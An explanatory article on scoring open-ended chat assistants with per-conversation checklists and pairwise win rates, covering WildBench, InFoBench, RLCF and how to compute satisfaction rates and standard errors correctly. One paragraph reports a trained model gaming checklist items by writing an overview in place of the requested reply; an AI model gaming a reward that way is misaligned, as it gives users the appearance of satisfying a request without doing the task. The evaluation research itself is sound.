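# Checklist satisfaction rates and pairwise win rates for comparing open-ended chat assistants, and how to report them statistically

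## Comparing two chat assistants when there is no single right answer

A chat assistant is a language model that replies to people's messages. Each time developers revise an assistant, they need to know whether the new version serves people better than the old one. They can count correct answers when a task has them, but most writing tasks and most requests for advice have no single correct answer. One way to compare two assistants on such conversations is to write a checklist for each conversation and have another language model mark which items each reply satisfies. The evaluator then reports the share of checklist items that each assistant satisfied and the share of conversations that each assistant won.

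### Why an answer key does not work

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) offered participants in a study of chat assistants a list of writing tasks that included a blog post about learning a new language as an adult. One good post might tell the story of a first conversation in the language, while another might set out a weekly study plan. The two could be equally useful and have almost no sentences in common, so a grader who used one as the answer key would have to mark the other wrong.

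*How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) gives the example of a request to name three cities in Europe, which many completely different answers satisfy. This is a milder case than a request for a blog post, because an examiner could list every European city and check replies against the list, but nobody could list every acceptable blog post.

Researchers have scored open-ended replies by measuring how closely they resemble a reference text. ROUGE, a common metric of this type, counts overlapping words, and BERTScore compares numerical representations of the two texts. *HELM Instruct* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues) gives an example of how these metrics fail. A user asks for a weekend idea, and the reference text recommends sports. A reply that suggests dinner with friends scores very low on both metrics, though the suggestion is fine. Adding a few more references would not help much, because the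 range of acceptable replies is so wide.

Requests with no single right answer are common. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, used a language model to sort short English queries from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The model classed 26,070 as open to many valid answers and 8,817 as closed. The sample left out long messages and multi-turn conversations, so the ratio of roughly three to one may not hold for all chat traffic.

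Some replies are still better than others when there is no answer key. A post about learning the piano, or one written for schoolchildren, would fail the language request. The things to check differ from one conversation to the next.

### Grading one reply or choosing between two

Either a language model, called a *judge*, or a person, called a *human rater*, scores or compares the replies. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), for example, GPT-4 compared two answers to a question about how the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life. It chose the answer with three clear examples over one that repeated itself.

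That was *pairwise judging*, in which the judge sees two replies side by side and picks the better one or declares a tie. In *pointwise judging*, the judge sees one reply at a time. It might give a blog post 7 out of 10 without knowing what the other assistant wrote.

Zheng and colleagues note that pointwise scores may miss subtle differences between two replies and are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts if the judge model changes. However, the number of pairs to judge grows quickly with the number of assistants, from 10 pairs for five assistants to 1,225 for fifty. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) chose pairwise comparison for human raters because it is hard to hold a large crowd to one grading scale, whereas anyone can say which of two replies they prefer.

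But a preference is only relative, so an assistant can win most of its comparisons and still be poor if its opponents are worse. Zhang and colleagues point out that a high rating on a pairwise leaderboard does not show whether a model invents facts 1% of the time or 50%.

"Better" is also vague. Another of their examples is a question about how to get the smell out of gym shoes. The short reply recommends washing the shoes or using a deodorizer, and the long one gives seven steps. A reader who wants detail will prefer the long reply, a reader in a hurry will prefer the short one, and both choices are reasonable. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 people to judge each pair of replies to open-ended queries, and the judges often disagreed.

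Checklists are meant to make "better" more specific. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) argue in *WildBench*, a benchmark of difficult requests from real users, that asking which reply is better can be ambiguous even for people, and that the answer gives little information about what was good or bad. They therefore gave every conversation a checklist, drafted by language models and reviewed by people. A *checklist item* is a yes-or-no question about a reply, written for one conversation. For example, one WildBench user wanted a poetic essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit, and one item for that conversation is whether the essay exceeds 1,200 words.

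The *checklist satisfaction rate* is the share of checklist items that an assistant's replies satisfy, so an assistant that satisfies eight out of ten items has a rate of 80%. The *win rate* is the share of comparisons that an assistant wins. A common method for handling ties counts each one as half a win, which gives the *tie-adjusted win rate*. An assistant with five wins, two ties and three losses has a tie-adjusted win rate of 60%, where 50% would mean that the two assistants are level.

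### The method step by step

The whole procedure has seven steps.

1. Take a conversation that ends with a message from the user.
2. Write a checklist for that conversation. Both assistants face the same items.
3. Give the conversation to both assistants and collect one reply from each.
4. Have the judge read each reply on its own and mark every item as satisfied or not.
5. Divide the number of satisfied items by the number of items. This gives two satisfaction rates, one for each reply.
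6. Compare the two rates. The higher one wins the conversation, and equal rates make a tie.
7. Repeat for every conversation in the collection, average the results, and put an interval around each average to show its uncertainty.

Here is an invented checklist for the language blog post, with invented marks for steps 4 and 5.

| Checklist item | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Is the reply a blog post about taking up a new language? | Yes | Yes |
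| Does it address adult learners in particular? | Yes | No |
| Does it give at least one concrete way to practise? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it deal with an obstacle adults meet, such as lack of time? | Yes | No |
| Does it avoid stock phrases? | No | Yes |
| Satisfaction rate | 80% | 60% |

Reply A wins this conversation. It would also have won if it had satisfied five checklist items and the other reply none, because a win records only which reply did better. The satisfaction rates show how large the gap is, which is one reason to report both measures.

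The judge in step 4 sees each reply separately, so this type of win rate is based on pointwise judging even though it compares two assistants. Other win rates come from a judge or a human rater who chose directly between two replies. Papers use the same name for both, so it helps to check which one a paper means.

### Samples, standard errors and confidence intervals

Evaluators cannot test an assistant on every conversation people might have with it, so they test it on a sample and hope the sample resembles the rest. Suppose assistant A wins 48 of 100 sampled conversations, ties 20 and loses 32. Its tie-adjusted win rate is 58%. A different 100 conversations from the same source would probably have given a different figure, perhaps 55% or 63%, even though neither assistant had changed.

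The *standard error* estimates how much the figure typically varies from one sample to another, which in this example is 4.4 percentage points. A *95% confidence interval* uses the standard error to give a range for the true win rate. Here it extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, from 49.4% to 66.6%. The 95% describes the procedure, meaning that if evaluators drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true win rate.

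This interval includes 50%, so the sample does not rule out that the assistants are equally good, even though A won 1.5 times as many conversations as it lost. With the same proportions in 1,000 conversations, the standard error would fall to 1.4 points and the interval would run from 55.3% to 60.7%, well above 50%. Ten times the data makes the interval only about three times narrower, because its width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

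An interval like this one accounts for random variation in which conversations were sampled, but not for a judge that consistently favours the wrong replies.

Standard errors and intervals are easy to confuse because authors write both with a ± sign. Suh and colleagues use the sign both ways in a single table. It gives half the width of the 95% interval for win rates but one standard error for satisfaction rates, so the reader has to roughly double the standard error before comparing it with the half-width.

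### History: how pairwise win rates became common

Most of this practice dates from 2023. In April of that year, researchers at UC Berkeley and elsewhere began collecting votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where a visitor puts any question to two anonymous models, votes for the better reply and only then learns which models wrote them. Zheng and colleagues described the site that June, along with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. They also reported that GPT-4 as a judge agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another, which made model judges look like a cheap substitute for human voters. AlpacaEval, also from 2023, built a leaderboard on that idea. According to Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard*, a judge compared each model's replies with those of one fixed opponent, OpenAI's Davinci003. GPT-4 Turbo had replaced Davinci003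 by the time Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected the benchmark for the judge's bias toward long replies. The benchmark's 805 instructions produce a win rate between 0% and 100%, and the opponent scores exactly 50% against itself. Chatbot Arena had about 240,000 votes by January 2024, as Chiang and colleagues report. The site, since renamed Arena, reported a total of more than 82 million votes in 2026.

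### A running example: which simulated user trains the best assistant?

A May 2026 study by Suh and colleagues reports both satisfaction rates and win rates for the same assistants on the same conversations. Assistants can learn from practice conversations, but conversations with real people are slow and costly to collect, so developers often have a second language model, called a *user simulator*, write the user's side. The simulator is usually an ordinary chat model instructed to play a user, and earlier research had found that such models make unusually cooperative and tidy users. The alternative is to train the simulator on messages that real people wrote. Suh and colleagues compared assistants trained with different simulators to find out which simulator produces the assistant that works best with real people.

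The five assistants compared are a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and four copies of it, each trained against a different simulator. Below, each trained assistant is referred to by the name of its simulator.

| Assistant | Who played the user during training |
|---|---|
| Initial | Nobody; this is the untrained original |
| RPUser1 | A chat model with instructions to play a user, from the first message on |
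| RPUser2 | A real person's opening message, then the same role-play |
| RPUser3 | As for RPUser2, but with a manner drawn at random, such as impatience or careless typing |
| SFTUser | A real person's opening message, then a model trained on real users' messages from WildChat |

The assistant and the simulator held a conversation of up to five exchanges, and two judge models scored the result from 0 to 10. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the assistant towards replies that earned higher scores. All four copies of the assistant had the same starting model, judges and scoring instructions, and all four simulators were derived from the same larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Any difference between two trained assistants should therefore come from their simulators or from chance variation between training runs.

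The main test used WildBench's 1,024 conversations. Each assistant was given the conversation up to and including the user's last message and wrote the next reply. The checklists contain 11,667 items in all, an average of 11.4 per conversation. Three judges, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, marked every item, and the majority verdict counted. None of these judges was used in training, which is a sensible precaution because an assistant can learn the quirks of the judge that rewards it. When two assistants were compared, the one that satisfied more items won the conversation. Five assistants make ten pairs, so the test yields five satisfaction rates and ten win rates.

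A test of this form can't measure how well an assistant steers a conversation, for example by asking a useful question early on, because the earlier turns are already written. The second test therefore used live conversations. Suh and colleagues recruited 283 paid participants through Prolific and compared only three of the five assistants, Initial, RPUser1 and SFTUser. Each participant worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement over at least five turns. At every turn, the participant saw two anonymous replies side by side in random positions, chose one and briefly explained why. The conversation then continued from the chosen reply. At least 90 people judged each pair of assistants, which gave at least 450 choices per pair. The second test had no checklist, so it produced win rates from human choices but no satisfaction rates.

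## How a checklist is written and scored

A satisfaction rate depends on the checklist as well as on the assistant. One reply might satisfy half the items on a demanding list and nearly all on a lenient one. To interpret the rate, a reader needs to know who wrote the items, what they worked from, how strictly the judge applied them and how the evaluator averaged the marks.

### WildBench's conversations and checklists

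WildBench's conversations come from WildChat, which Lin and colleagues narrowed in stages. They removed very short and very long requests, and conversations that were toxic, not in English or longer than five turns. They also removed near-duplicates and kept only the last conversation from each device, so that no user would supply many similar tasks. Three language models then rated the difficulty of each request, and Lin and colleagues dropped those that all three rated easy. They sampled 1,500 of the rest, keeping roughly WildChat's mix of writing, coding, planning and other tasks. Human reviewers removed requests that made no sense, which left 1,024.

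Because of the difficulty filter, an assistant that satisfies half of WildBench's items would probably do better on everyday requests.

GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus drafted the checklists. Lin and colleagues combined the two models' questions so that the checklists would not reflect the biases of just one model. Human reviewers then checked that each question was clear and relevant.

The published descriptions of these lists give different lengths. Lin and colleagues report 5 to 10 questions per task, whereas Suh and colleagues count an average of 11.4. Perhaps each model drafted 5 to 10 questions and the combined lists were longer. Evaluators who reuse the benchmark should count the items themselves, since list length affects some satisfaction rates.

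Some items need very little judgement, such as "Are all tweets within the 250–280 character limit?", which Suh and colleagues reproduce. In the request for a poetic essay on the G20 summit, the user also asked for an extensive vocabulary, plenty of data and some ancient Indian history. One item for this request is "Does the essay include ancient Indian historical references as requested by the user?", and most judges would probably give the same answer. Another combines beautiful language, poetic language and extensive vocabulary in a single question, so under strict marking an essay in beautiful but simple language fails the whole item. A third begins "Is the essay structured in a clear and logical manner", although the user never mentioned structure.

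### Items that go beyond the request

Lin and colleagues print six checklist items for the G20 essay. If these were the whole checklist, a rambling essay that did everything the user asked for would satisfy five of the six, or 83%. A tidy essay with no Indian history would also score 83%, even though it didn't follow the instructions.

Adding an item that both assistants satisfy narrows the gap between their scores. Current chat models would usually satisfy an item asking for clear structure, for example. Adding that item to a list of five would reduce a one-item difference from 20 percentage points to about 17.

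It isn't obviously a mistake to include items that the request never mentioned, though. People who ask for an essay generally want one they can follow, but they rarely say so. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) hand-labelled 89 of the model-written items that had brought a judge's verdicts closer to people's. About 60% reflected key parts of the request, and about 30% covered something important that the request had left out. A WildBench satisfaction rate is therefore best read as a measure of both instruction following and general quality.

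### Other ways to write a checklist

*InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) stays much closer to the user's words. It splits each of 500 instructions into its separate requirements, producing 2,250 yes-or-no questions. One instruction is to write ten one-sentence hotel reviews from ten customers, five positive and five negative, each with a numbered label, followed by a two-sentence summary. This instruction became eight questions, such as whether every review is one sentence long. A subject expert wrote each instruction and its questions, and a second expert checked them. The resulting rate is close to a pure measure of instruction following. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out truthfulness and harmlessness, which aren't among the instructions' requirements.

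Experts are slow and expensive, so later methods use a language model to write the checklist. The simplest, TICK (Cook et al., 2024), uses a single prompt to turn the user's request into a list of yes-or-no questions. Furuhashi and colleagues report that the original prompt included a few examples and limited each list to two to eight items.

A model that writes a checklist from the request alone may do little more than rephrase the request as questions. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) therefore also show the model candidate replies. Their method is part of a training procedure called reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF). Four small models first write replies of varying quality. A larger model then lists the ways a reply could fail, turns each one into a checklist item and gives it an importance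 between 0 and 100.

Viswanathan and colleagues compared the two approaches on InFoBench's instructions. Judging 50 of them by hand, they preferred the candidate-based list in 56% of cases and the direct list in 38%. The candidate-based lists gained most on keeping each item to a single requirement, scoring 90% against 68%. GPT-4o, judging all 500 instructions, also preferred the candidate-based lists overall, by 51% to 41%. For completeness, the candidate-based lists scored higher than the direct lists in the human ratings (82% to 74%) but lower in GPT-4o's (65% to 69%). If the candidates are weak, their failures may not be the ones that separate two strong assistants.

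In the same project, Viswanathan and colleagues found that a model trained to satisfy checklist items sometimes gamed them by writing a high-level overview of a reply instead of the reply itself. They then added an item to every checklist, with the maximum importance, on whether the reply addresses the request directly and suits its context. Suh and colleagues trained their assistants on overall scores rather than checklist items, so those assistants had no direct opportunity to learn to do this.

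For specialised subjects, some evaluators still rely on experts. HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of medical language models, 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to develop it. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 business experts wrote 413 questions, each with 5 to 10 criteria, based on cases they had worked on.

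One EuroExec question is about a German grocery chain considering an expansion into Italy. The criteria include weighing the political risk of job cuts, which is not in the question. This is a good reason to hire an expert, who knows what a supervisory board will worry about. But experts can also write criteria that conflict with the question. Arnal and colleagues used a language model to check each list against its question, and it rejected a list for a taco chain that wanted one menu for all its venues in Spain, because the list gave credit for recommending regional solutions instead.

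The experts also had to make their questions difficult. They rewrote the question, the criteria or both until a language model satisfied no more than 60% of the criteria on average, which took about 30 attempts per question. Low rates on EuroExec are partly due to this filter, but the criteria are achievable. Experts wrote their own answers to 33 of the questions, and these satisfied 94.9% of the criteria when graded by other experts who did not know who had written them. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, satisfied 54.8% on the same questions.

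All of these methods write a new list for each request. *AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026), a software library that implements ten published methods, also includes some that write one list for an entire collection of requests, for example by turning reviewers' comments into general questions. The advantage of a shared list is that every reply is checked against the same number of items. But it can't include anything as specific as ancient Indian history, so it suits uniform tasks such as summarising news articles better than open conversation.

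### Evidence that checklists help

In the most direct test of checklists on WildBench, Lin and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo score replies from 1 to 10, with and without a checklist in its instructions. The correlation between the models' average scores and their Chatbot Arena ratings was 0.905 without the checklist and 0.925 with it.

This improvement is small and based on little data. The paper's main comparison with Chatbot Arena covers 14 models, so a 95% interval around a correlation of 0.925 runs from about 0.77 to 0.98. Both correlations presumably use the same models, which would make the difference between them more reliable than that interval suggests. However, the main results list 0.940 for what appears to be the same score, a discrepancy nearly as large as the effect of the checklist.

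There is better evidence that checklists help people agree. Qin and colleagues asked three experts to assess replies to 50 instructions, first with an overall score from 1 to 5 and then by answering the yes-or-no questions. Qin and colleagues used each set of marks to decide which of two models did better on each instruction, or whether the two tied. Agreement among the experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.284 with overall scores and 0.532 with the questions. The experts always gave the overall score first, so they already knew the replies when they answered the questions, which may explain part of the increase.

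Arnal and colleagues found a similar pattern with two evaluators per reply. The correlation between evaluators was 0.52 for the share of criteria satisfied and 0.29 for scores on general qualities such as reasoning and communication. However, evaluators can agree on which criteria a reply satisfies even if the checklist omits important ones.

Zhou and Tan tested whether counting satisfied checklist items identifies the reply people prefer. They took 100 pairs of replies from RewardBench, a benchmark in which the better reply of each pair is known. GPT-5 mini wrote a checklist for each request, and GPT-5 marked both replies against it.

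| Method | Preferred reply scored higher | Tie | Preferred reply scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| TICK | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| RLCF, from candidate replies | 70 | 14 | 16 |

With ties counted as half a win, the preferred reply won 82.5% of the time under TICK and 77% under RLCF, both far above the 50% expected by chance. A hundred pairs are too few to tell which method is better. Zhou and Tan also didn't run a judge without a checklist on the same pairs, so the experiment shows that checklist scores predict preferences but not that the checklist improved the judging.

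Furuhashi and colleagues made that comparison, with mixed results. They tested eight judge models with six ways of generating checklists, for 48 combinations. Each judge first assessed every case ten times without a checklist. The researchers then added a checklist only where the ten verdicts were inconsistent, on the theory that checklists help mainly when the judge is uncertain. This selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations when the task was to choose between two replies, but in none when the task was to score a single reply from 1 to 5.

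Part of the contrast may come from the amount of data, since the pairwise task had 885 pairs and the scoring task had only 250 replies. In the pairwise task, six of the eight judges did worst with no checklist. No method of generating checklists was best for every judge and task. For instance, TICK's prompt worked best for three judges in the pairwise task but worst for one judge in the scoring task.

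Furuhashi and colleagues also removed items one at a time from the InFoBench checklists that had moved a judge's scores away from people's scores. Removing an item brought the scores closer in 599 of 1,472 cases (41%), though usually by very little. Many of the unhelpful items resembled ones that human experts had written. The researchers take this as a sign that the human scores may be inconsistent, which is plausible given how poorly the InFoBench experts agreed on overall scores.

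These results don't transfer directly to the method that Suh and colleagues use, which counts checklist items and asks for no overall score. In both the WildBench experiment and the one by Furuhashi and colleagues, the judge used the checklist as an aid and then gave an overall score. Suh and colleagues' judges do see one reply at a time, the setting where Furuhashi and colleagues found no reliable benefit, but because of the difference in scoring, the test by Zhou and Tan is the closest match.

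### Marking the items

Lin and colleagues told the judge to use the checklist as a guide but not be limited to it, both when scoring a single reply and when comparing two. Suh and colleagues adapted the single-reply prompt and removed the permission to go beyond the checklist. Their judge marks each item true or false, with a sentence or two of reasoning, and must treat the items independently.

As a result, a quality that no item covers does not affect the score. If the G20 essay contained an insulting remark about the reader, a judge giving an overall score could deduct points for it, but a judge using only the six published items could not.

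An item counts as satisfied only if the reply meets it "clearly and sufficiently", and a reply that partly meets it but has notable gaps is marked false. Qin and colleagues are stricter and count even a minor deviation as a no. If one of the ten hotel reviews runs to two sentences, the reply fails that item just as it would if all ten did.

Arnal and colleagues instead give half a point for a criterion that the reply partly meets. A reply that meets three of eight criteria, partly meets two and misses three scores 50% under their rule and 37.5% under the rule of Suh and colleagues. For the grocery question, one expert gave a memo 2 out of 8 and another gave it 1.5. If partly met criteria had earned no points, the lower score could have been at most 1.

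Other designs allow more than a true or false mark. Viswanathan and colleagues sample 25 ratings from the judge for each item, on a scale from 0 to 100, and average them. Where a short program can check an item exactly, such as whether a word appears in the reply, they average the program's result with the judge's. Furuhashi and colleagues let the judge mark an item as not applicable. Because marking rules differ, satisfaction rates from different papers are rarely comparable, even when the papers use the same checklists.

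Suh and colleagues use GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 as judges and take their majority vote on each checklist item. The vote corrects an error made by one judge but not an error that two of them share. Because the judges vote item by item, the final score can be higher or lower than all three judges' own scores, as in this invented example.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Score |
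|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | True | True | False | 67% |
| Judge 2 | True | False | True | 67% |
| Judge 3 | False | True | True | 67% |
| Majority | True | True | True | 100% |

A reply gets full marks when each judge marks only one item false and no two judges pick the same item. It scores zero if each judge instead marks only one item true, again with no two picking the same one.

### Four satisfaction rates

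Suppose there are $N$ conversations and conversation $i$ has $m_i$ checklist items. Let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if the reply satisfies item $j$ of conversation $i$, and 0 if it doesn't. The rate for a single conversation is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{j=1}^{m_i} s_{ij}.$$

The *per-conversation average*, or macro-average, is the mean of these rates:

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i.$$

The *pooled rate*, or micro-average, ignores the boundaries between conversations and divides all the satisfied items by all the items:

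$$P = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j s_{ij}}{\sum_i m_i}.$$

Qin and colleagues use the pooled rate under the name Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio.

The per-conversation average and the pooled rate can differ substantially. Suppose an assistant satisfies 4 of 4 items in one conversation and 4 of 16 in another. Its rates are 100% and 25%, so the per-conversation average is 62.5%. The pooled rate is 8 of 20 items, or 40%, because pooling gives the second conversation, with its four times longer list, four times the weight of the first.

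In general, the difference between the two is

$$P - A = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(m, r)}{\bar m},$$

where $\bar m$ is the average number of items per conversation and the covariance measures whether conversations with long lists tend to have high or low rates. If list length has nothing to do with how well the assistant does, or if all lists are equally long, the two rates coincide. If long lists go with difficult requests, as they easily might, the pooled rate is lower.

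InFoBench's hard instructions average 6.3 questions each and its easy ones 2.7, so the hard half of the benchmark supplies 69% of the questions. Among the six models that Qin and colleagues tested, Claude 2.1 was unusual in doing better on the hard instructions (87.9%) than on the easy ones (82.9%). Its pooled rate of 86.4% put it third. Weighting the two sets by their number of instructions instead of questions would give it about 85.4% and put it fifth.

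The per-conversation average is usually better for comparing chat assistants because it gives each user's request the same weight. The pooled rate gives some requests more weight only because the models that drafted their checklists wrote more questions. Suh and colleagues report a "standard error of the mean" with their overall rates, which suggests they averaged over conversations.

Suh and colleagues do use the pooled formula when they break the results down by type of item. They used GPT-5 to identify which items test any of nine qualities, such as numerical accuracy or clarity, and computed a rate for each quality. The assistant trained with SFTUser improved most over the untrained one on neutrality and cultural sensitivity, on specificity and detail, and on clarity. It showed no significant change on numerical accuracy, code correctness, or length and format. This suggests that training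 changed how the assistant addresses people more than how well it solves problems.

A win rate alone could not have shown this, though the categories are rather loose. For instance, one example under clarity is whether the reply identifies a team's successes and challenges, which looks more like a question about content.

The *weighted rate* allows some items to matter more than others. If item $j$ of conversation $i$ has importance $w_{ij}$, the rate for that conversation becomes

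$$r_i^{w} = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\, s_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}},$$

and the evaluator can average it over conversations as before. Suppose four items have importances of 100, 50, 30 and 20, and a reply satisfies all but the first. Its unweighted rate is 75%, but its weighted rate is only 50%. Weights can stop an assistant from making up for a serious omission with several trivial successes. The difficulty is that somebody has to choose them. In RLCF a language model does so, and another model might choose differently. WildBench's items, as Suh and colleagues count them, all have the same weight, so clear structure matters as much as the historical references that the user explicitly asked for.

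Finally, the *all-items-satisfied rate* is the share of conversations in which the reply satisfies the entire list:

$$H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \prod_{j=1}^{m_i} s_{ij}.$$

The product is 1 only if every item is satisfied. In the example with 4 of 4 and 4 of 16 items, one of the two replies satisfies every item, so the rate is 50%. Viswanathan and colleagues report this as the hard satisfaction rate for one of their benchmarks. It fits their definition of a checklist, under which a reply is acceptable if and only if it satisfies every item.

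The share of replies that satisfy every item falls quickly as lists get longer. An assistant with a 90% chance of satisfying each item independently would complete a list of four 66% of the time and a list of eleven only 31% of the time. WildBench's lists are long and include items that users never asked for, so a reply could easily please its user and still count as a failure.

None of the first three rates measures how bad the worst replies are. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* describes this problem on HealthBench, where models with high average scores were still unreliable in emergencies.

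### The standard error of a satisfaction rate

WildBench has 11,667 items, and it is tempting to treat them as 11,667 separate observations. With a rate of 51.1%, the usual formula for a proportion would give a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.511 \times 0.489}{11{,}667}} \approx 0.0046,$$

or 0.46 percentage points. Suh and colleagues report 1.0, more than twice as much.

The smaller figure is wrong because the items for one conversation all apply to the same reply, so they are not independent. If the assistant misreads the request, it will probably fail most of them, and if it refuses to answer, it may fail them all.

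As an extreme case, suppose an assistant satisfies all ten checklist items in each of five conversations and none of the ten in each of another five. Its satisfaction rate is 50%. Treating the 100 items as independent gives a standard error of 5 percentage points. But the result for the first item in a conversation reveals the results for the other nine, so there are only ten independent observations, and the correct standard error is about 17 points.

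The remedy is to treat each conversation as one observation. For the per-conversation average, the evaluator computes the standard deviation of the rates $r_i$ and divides it by the square root of the number of conversations:

$$\operatorname{SE}(A) = \frac{s_r}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad s_r^2 = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(r_i - A)^2.$$

This method makes no assumption about how the items within a conversation are related. If the items are positively correlated, the rates $r_i$ are more spread out and the standard error is larger. If they are independent, the standard error is close to the one from the simple formula.

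A standard error of 1.0 points with 1,024 conversations implies that the rates for single conversations have a standard deviation of about 32 points, so the assistant does very well on some requests and very badly on others. The overall rate is about as precise as it would be with 2,500 independent items, roughly a fifth of the actual number. Adding conversations would therefore improve precision more than lengthening the checklists.

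The pooled rate needs a slightly different formula, because the number of items also varies from one sample of conversations to another:

$$\operatorname{SE}(P) \approx \frac{1}{\bar m}\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i m_i^2\,(r_i - P)^2}{N(N-1)}}.$$

It still has one term per conversation. An evaluator can instead resample whole conversations with their complete checklists, recompute the rate each time and take the standard deviation of those rates.

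Here are the satisfaction rates and standard errors that Suh and colleagues report for the five assistants, with the 95% intervals they imply.

| Assistant | Satisfaction rate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 51.1% | 1.0 | 49.1% to 53.1% |
| RPUser1 | 53.6% | 1.0 | 51.6% to 55.6% |
| RPUser2 | 56.6% | 1.0 | 54.6% to 58.6% |
| RPUser3 | 57.7% | 1.0 | 55.7% to 59.7% |
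| SFTUser | 61.5% | 0.9 | 59.7% to 63.3% |

The intervals in the first two rows, Initial and RPUser1, overlap when computed with the correct standard error. With the incorrect figure of 0.46 points, the interval for Initial would end at 52.0% and the one for RPUser1 would begin at 52.7%, so the two assistants would appear clearly different.

Both assistants answered the same 1,024 conversations, and a request that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Separate intervals don't account for this, so their overlap doesn't prove that the assistants are equally good. It is better to subtract one assistant's rate from the other's within each conversation and calculate the standard error of the mean difference. This requires the results for each conversation, which a table of averages does not contain.

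## Deciding which assistant won a conversation

A satisfaction rate describes one assistant at a time, but a win rate also needs a rule for deciding who won each conversation. Under some rules, the judge scores each reply separately and the scores are then compared. Under others, the judge compares both replies directly, either as a whole or on each checklist item. The choice of rule can determine whether the same two replies tie or one clearly wins.

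### Counting satisfied items

Suh and colleagues use the simplest rule: the assistant that satisfies more items wins, and equal counts make a tie. If $s_{ij}^A$ and $s_{ij}^B$ are the marks that assistants A and B receive on item $j$ of conversation $i$, the margin is

$$D_i = \sum_{j=1}^{m_i} \left(s_{ij}^A - s_{ij}^B\right).$$

A wins if $D_i$ is positive, B wins if it is negative, and they tie if it is zero. Each term in $D_i$ is 1 if only A satisfies the item, −1 if only B does, and 0 if both or neither do, so those last items don't affect the result.

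The win rate uses only the sign of $D_i$, so it doesn't show the size of the margin. It also doesn't show which items the two responses differed on, so the rambling G20 essay ties with the tidy one that lacks Indian history.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares weighted rates, which can separate the two essays. The paper also notes that an evaluator can work out the winner from the item marks if both replies were marked on the same checklist, but cannot recover the marks from a record of who won. An evaluator who keeps the marks can later reweight the items, drop a bad one or require a margin of two without running the judge again.

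With several assistants, counting satisfied checklist items takes fewer judgements than comparing replies side by side. If three judges each mark five replies to each of WildBench's 1,024 conversations, they make 15,360 judgements, which are enough to compare all ten pairs of assistants. Showing the same judges every pair side by side would take 30,720 judgements, or twice that if they read each pair in both orders. Order can't affect a count, because the judge never sees two replies together.

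### Judging the replies side by side

WildBench's own pairwise measure, WB-Reward, puts both replies in front of the judge. Lin and colleagues compute it as follows.

1. Give GPT-4-Turbo, the judge, the conversation, the checklist and two replies labelled A and B. One reply comes from the model under test and the other from a *baseline*, a fixed model that serves as the opponent.
2. Have the judge analyse each reply, then write down where the two are equally good, where A is better and where B is better.
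3. Have it choose one of five verdicts. Its instructions allow a tie but ask it to use that verdict "sparingly".
4. Score the verdict from the tested model's side: +1 for much better, +0.5 for slightly better, 0 for a tie, −0.5 for slightly worse and −1 for much worse.
5. Average the scores over all 1,024 conversations.
6. Repeat with two other baselines and average the three results.

The baselines, from strongest to weakest, are GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-2-70B-chat. Lin and colleagues multiply the scores by 100. GPT-4o, for instance, scored 1.5 against GPT-4-Turbo, 46.3 against Haiku and 59.3 against Llama-2, for an average of 35.7.

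Two evenly matched models have a WB-Reward of 0 and a win rate of 50%. Adding 1 to the unmultiplied WB-Reward and halving the result converts it to a win rate, so 0.357 becomes 67.9%. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark that also uses five verdicts, scores them directly on the win-rate scale as 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.

Even after conversion, the figure is not the share of conversations won, because a slight win earns less than a full point. A model that is slightly better in every conversation has a WB-Reward of 0.5, and so does one that is much better in three quarters of them and much worse in the rest, although their ordinary win rates are 100% and 75%. Counting "much better" as exactly twice "slightly better" is also just a convention.

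The verdict can reflect qualities that no checklist item names, unlike a count of satisfied items. But it comes with only some written reasons and no marks for individual items, so an evaluator can't compute a satisfaction rate or see whether one assistant improved mainly on clarity. It is also hard to tell how much the checklist influenced the verdict.

Side-by-side verdicts can also depend on which reply comes first. A common precaution is to judge each pair in both orders, as *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes for the benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto. *Before the Action* does the same and averages the two verdicts.

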